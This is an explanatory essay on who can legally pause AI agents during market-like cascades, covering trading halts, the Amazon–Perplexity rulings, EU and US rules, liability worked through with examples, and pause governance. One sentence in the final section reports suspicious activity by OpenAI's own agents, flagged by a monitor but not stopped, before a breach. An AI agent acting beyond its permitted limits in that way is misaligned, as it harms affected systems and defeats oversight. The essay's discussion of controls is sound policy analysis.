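In the 1970s the SEC kept trading in Canadian Javelin's shares suspended for more than a year, despite the ten-day limit, by issuing one order after another. An investor challenged this, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC couldn't keep renewing a suspension on the same facts.

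Investors who lose money because of a halt usually can't recover it from the exchange. Judges, not Congress, gave exchanges absolute immunity from damages claims when they act as regulators, reasoning that the exchange is doing work the SEC would otherwise have to do. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), an investment firm had bought shares during a sudden fall and sold them after the halt that followed. Nasdaq then cancelled the trades made during the fall, so the firm had sold shares it no longer owned. The court found Nasdaq immune, even against a claim of fraud.

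Lawsuits over Facebook's stock market debut on 18 May 2012 tested how far the immunity goes. A software fault left more than 30,000 orders stuck in Nasdaq's system for over two hours, and trading went ahead anyway. In 2013, a federal judge dismissed investors' claims about the failure to halt trading, because Nasdaq made that decision as a regulator. The judge let them pursue claims about how Nasdaq had designed and tested its software, because that was ordinary business. The immunity didn't protect Nasdaq from its own supervisor, the SEC, to which it paid a $10 million penalty. Nasdaq also set up a $62 million scheme for brokers' losses.

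### Suspending a customer

Most of a company's power to stop the AI agents it deals with comes from contracts. Terms of service for hosted models commonly let the provider suspend a customer who breaks the usage rules or endangers the service. Marketplaces reserve similar rights over buyers and sellers. A suspension can take effect in seconds, but it reaches only the customers of the company that imposes it.

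Contract terms written to deal with abuse may not cover a cascade. A shopper whose agent joins a rush for headphones hasn't broken any rule, so a marketplace that suspends the account could be in breach of contract. A company that expects to take part in pauses would do better to state in its terms what triggers a pause, how long it can last and any compensation.

### Can a shop keep an agent out?

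A shop may have no contract with the company that made a visiting agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court put it on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The outcome depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the assistant works:

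1. The user's own browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people who use agents criminals.

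McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the decision is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. An agent that contacts a shop from its maker's servers might fare worse in court, because the maker would be doing more of what the judges attributed to the user.

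The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same article, recalls a 2007 case that looks closer to a rush of shopping agents. Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. RMG apparently also relayed the brokers' requests through many internet addresses, which made them harder to block. Goldman suggests that a software company could become legally responsible if it helps its users enough, but nobody knows yet how much help that would take. He also asks what the Perplexity decision means for users, since a shop that can't sue the agent's maker may still have a claim against its own customers.

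The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law.

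Amazon's block took effect in an evening, whereas its lawsuit had been running for ten months. Only the block is fast enough for a cascade that lasts minutes, but it covers a single shop and works only if that shop can recognise the agent. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.

### What governments can order

European regulators have the broadest powers. If a national authority finds that an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 of the EU's AI Act lets it order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system, with at most 15 working days to do so. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

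An order under either article would come too late for a 15-minute emergency. A price war between headphone sellers would probably fall outside Article 79 anyway, since the sellers lose profits and nobody's health or safety is at risk.

The crisis mechanism in Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a joint pause because one decision can address several companies. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, during a serious threat to public security or public health. The Commission can act only after a board of national regulators recommends it. It can then require the companies to take measures for up to three months, and can extend that period once by up to the same length. But each company chooses its own measures, so one might slow its agents while another adds a warning label.

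US state laws mainly give officials information. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California already requires reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these duties stops a running agent. A state attorney general could ask a court for an emergency injunction under other laws, but would first have to identify the companies involved and then persuade a judge.

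Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. These powers concern what a model can do, but a cascade can arise among agents whose models are each safe on their own.

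| Source of power | Who may act | Against whom | How fast | Many companies at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Provider or platform | Its own customers | Seconds | No |
| Technical block | A website | Agents it can recognise | Minutes to hours | No |
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | The company responsible for a risky system | An investigation, then up to 15 working days | Case by case |
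| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | No fixed deadline | Case by case |
| Digital Services Act, Article 36 | European Commission | Very large platforms and search engines | Probably days or longer | Yes |
| State reporting and audit laws | State officials | Large AI developers | Reports due after 72 hours or 15 days | Yes, but no power to pause |
| The three federal proposals | A new US regulator | Developers of advanced models | Not in force | Possibly, if Congress passes one |

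The companies that can act within minutes can't compel one another to act, and public bodies with authority over many companies need days or weeks. Reid and colleagues found that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks from interacting agents. Nobody currently seems able to order a short pause across the open web.

### The Bank of England's question

Financial regulators are better placed because they already supervise the firms and markets that trading agents would use. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the idea of a market-wide control for AI trading. Breeden (2026) says in *Agents of change* that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. But agents that respond alike to the same trigger could make a stressed market more volatile.

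The Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations of this. Breeden said the work could explore whether markets need an emergency control, such as a kill switch, to restrict or halt all trading when malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. Breeden didn't say in the speech whether markets need such a control or who would operate it.

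To halt trading today, an exchange needs to know only that the price has fallen 7 percent. To halt it because AI models are faulty, somebody would have to establish that they are, which could take longer than the crash. A simpler version could keep the price as the trigger and stop only the AI agents, if exchanges required firms to label the agents' orders.

Breeden thinks the main open issues in payments are how people consent to several transactions at once, how companies settle disputes and who is liable for mistakes. She doubts a person can realistically approve everything an agent does, and says existing regulation "was not built" with autonomous agents in mind.

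### A bargain lost to a pause

Suppose a small electronics shop has told its agent to buy 400 pairs of headphones on a marketplace, where a wholesaler is offering them for $150 each until 2:10 p.m. At 2:00, an industry body orders a pause in headphone purchases until 2:15 because of what turns out to be a false alarm. When purchases resume, the price is $180 each, and the shop buys anyway because it needs the stock.

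extra cost = 400 × ($180 − $150) = $12,000

The shop is the principal, and under typical US rules it would have trouble passing the loss on to anybody else:

| Possible defendant | What it did | The shop's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Refused the order | Its terms may allow pauses, or limit damages to a year's fees, for example $1,500 |
| Model provider | Refused the agent's requests | It sold access to a model and promised nothing about headphones |
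| Payment company | Nothing | It never received a payment to process |
| Industry body | Ordered the pause | It has no contract with the shop, and courts often reject negligence claims between strangers over purely financial losses |

Even if the marketplace broke its contract, the shop might recover only $1,500 and bear the other $10,500 itself.

The payment company's position changes if the order went through just before 2:00 and the payment failed just after. When a consumer pays from a bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally makes the bank liable for damage caused by failing to carry out a properly ordered transfer. The bank has a defence if the cause was beyond its control. A binding order from a regulator would probably qualify, but a request from an industry body the bank had chosen to join might not. The law protects only consumers, so the shop couldn't use it.

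The $12,000 went to the wholesaler, which sold at $180 what it had offered at $150. An operator estimating the overall loss from a false halt should therefore leave out such transfers and count the delays, failed tasks and extra work. But the transfer also creates a motive for abuse, because a wholesaler with influence over the industry body could profit from a false alarm raised ten minutes before its own offer expired.

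### When nobody orders a pause

Now suppose the alarm is real and nobody acts on it. The rush pushes the price to $250, and the shop's agent buys 400 pairs. The next day the price is back to $150, so the shop has overpaid by $40,000.

It probably still has to pay. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The shop could try to shift the loss in three directions:

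- **To the provider**, if it knew of a fault that made its agents overbid and kept quiet about it. An agent that simply followed a poor instruction gives the shop a much weaker case.
- **To the marketplace**, if it had promised to stop runaway sales. Without a promise or a legal duty, a company generally isn't liable for failing to protect others from a loss it didn't cause. Advertising a circuit breaker could therefore increase a marketplace's legal risk.
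- **To the payment company**, if the agent exceeded its authority. A signed mandate with a limit of $200 would show that it had. If the mandate allowed $300, the same document would help the payment company prove that the shop had agreed.

Consumers have more protection against unauthorised payments, but a payment made by an agent they deliberately gave access to may count as authorised. The Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is its user's tool supports this reading, although the court was interpreting a different law.

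New rules may move some of these losses to software makers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient harmed because a defective agent failed to order insulin might have a claim, but the shop that overpaid for headphones wouldn't. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer.

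### How liability moves the threshold

These rules affect when a company will order a pause. The break-even rule compared C, the cost of a false halt, with L, the loss that a justified halt avoids. A company that looks only at its own finances counts only the parts it has to pay. If it pays a share a of the first and a share b of the second, it will halt when the probability of a real cascade is above:

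aC ÷ (aC + bL)

With the earlier figures of $1 million for C and $10 million for L, the threshold varies enormously:

| Share of a false halt's cost it pays | Share of an avoidable loss it pays | Probability needed before it halts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 5% | 67% |
| 5% | 100% | 0.5% |

The third row may be the most realistic for a marketplace. A marketplace's customers can complain about a pause, while most victims of a cascade are strangers who would struggle to sue. Such a marketplace would wait until a disaster was more likely than not before pausing. The fourth row describes a company that would halt at almost every alarm. The second row shows that the company doesn't have to pay for all losses, as long as it pays similar shares of both kinds.

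Under the formula, an exchange with full immunity pays neither share, so it has no financial reason to decide either way. That arrangement is tolerable because the SEC approves the exchange's rules and can fine it. Agent platforms have no such supervisor, so copying the immunity alone would remove the threat of lawsuits without adding a regulator's oversight. It would make more sense to protect a company from claims only if it followed a published rule, kept its records, ended the pause on time and did not act to hurt a competitor.

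A common fund could then compensate people like the shop owner. If false pauses caused four $1 million losses a year, a yearly contribution of 40 cents from each of 10 million accounts would cover them. The fund would have to cap each claim, or some people would tell their agents to place orders they expected a pause to block.

### Industry, regulator or automatic rule?

People who have the power to stop agents may not use it. When a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents in June 2026, on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a pause depended on staff at several companies, each of them could hesitate in the same way.

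| | Industry body | Regulator | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, if members have agreed on a procedure | Hours or days, or less with a standing emergency power | Seconds |
| Accountability | To its members | To courts and elected officials | To whoever wrote and approved the rule |
| Likely abuse | Members slow a rival or protect their prices | Officials yield to political pressure or keep extending the pause | Somebody sets off the trigger on purpose |
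| Appeal | Whatever the contract provides | A court | Only afterwards, against the rule or its operator |

*An industry body* can draw on engineers at its member companies, who will usually notice an overloaded service first and know which tasks they can interrupt safely. It can also act in several countries at once without waiting for governments to agree. It is therefore a good choice for technical faults in which every member wants the same outcome, but a poor one for price wars, where members' profits depend on the decision and competition law limits what they may agree to.

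*A regulator* can force a company to pause when it would rather keep trading. It can also consider people who aren't anybody's customers, such as a patient whose pharmacy can't get deliveries. Anyone who objects can go to court, as the investor in the Canadian Javelin case did. These advantages matter most for pauses that last hours or days. To order a pause of minutes, a regulator would have to watch traffic around the clock, and it would currently have little data to work with.

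*An automatic rule* takes effect without delay and applies equally to large and small companies. Everyone can debate it beforehand, when nobody yet knows who will lose money. Stock exchanges chose this method for their market-wide halts, and it's easily the best of the three for the first few minutes. But it depends on a reliable trigger, and agents outside finance don't have one as clear as a stock index.

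A sensible arrangement could let an automatic rule slow activity for five minutes. Duty officers at the companies could extend that to 15 minutes under a procedure a regulator had approved in advance, and anything longer would need an order from the regulator. Stock exchanges work roughly this way, with automatic halts of 15 minutes and SEC suspensions of up to ten business days.

Whoever orders a pause, the people affected have reason to ask four questions. Did they know the rule beforehand? Does the decision-maker gain from the pause? Does it end by itself? Can somebody independent review it? Amazon's block on Muse does well on the first, because Amazon's customers had accepted the conditions and saw a message explaining the block. It does badly on the other three, because Amazon has its own shopping assistant, it set no end date, and Muse users have nobody independent to appeal to. Amazon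 may not owe anyone these safeguards when it decides who can use its own shop, but a body that can stop purchases at other people's shops should have to provide them.

No court could hear an appeal during a 15-minute pause, so the review has to come afterwards. The reviewer must be able to see the logs, say publicly whether the trigger was met and award compensation. If a pause lasts a day or more, a quick hearing while it is still in force would help the electronics shop much more than a favourable ruling ten months later.
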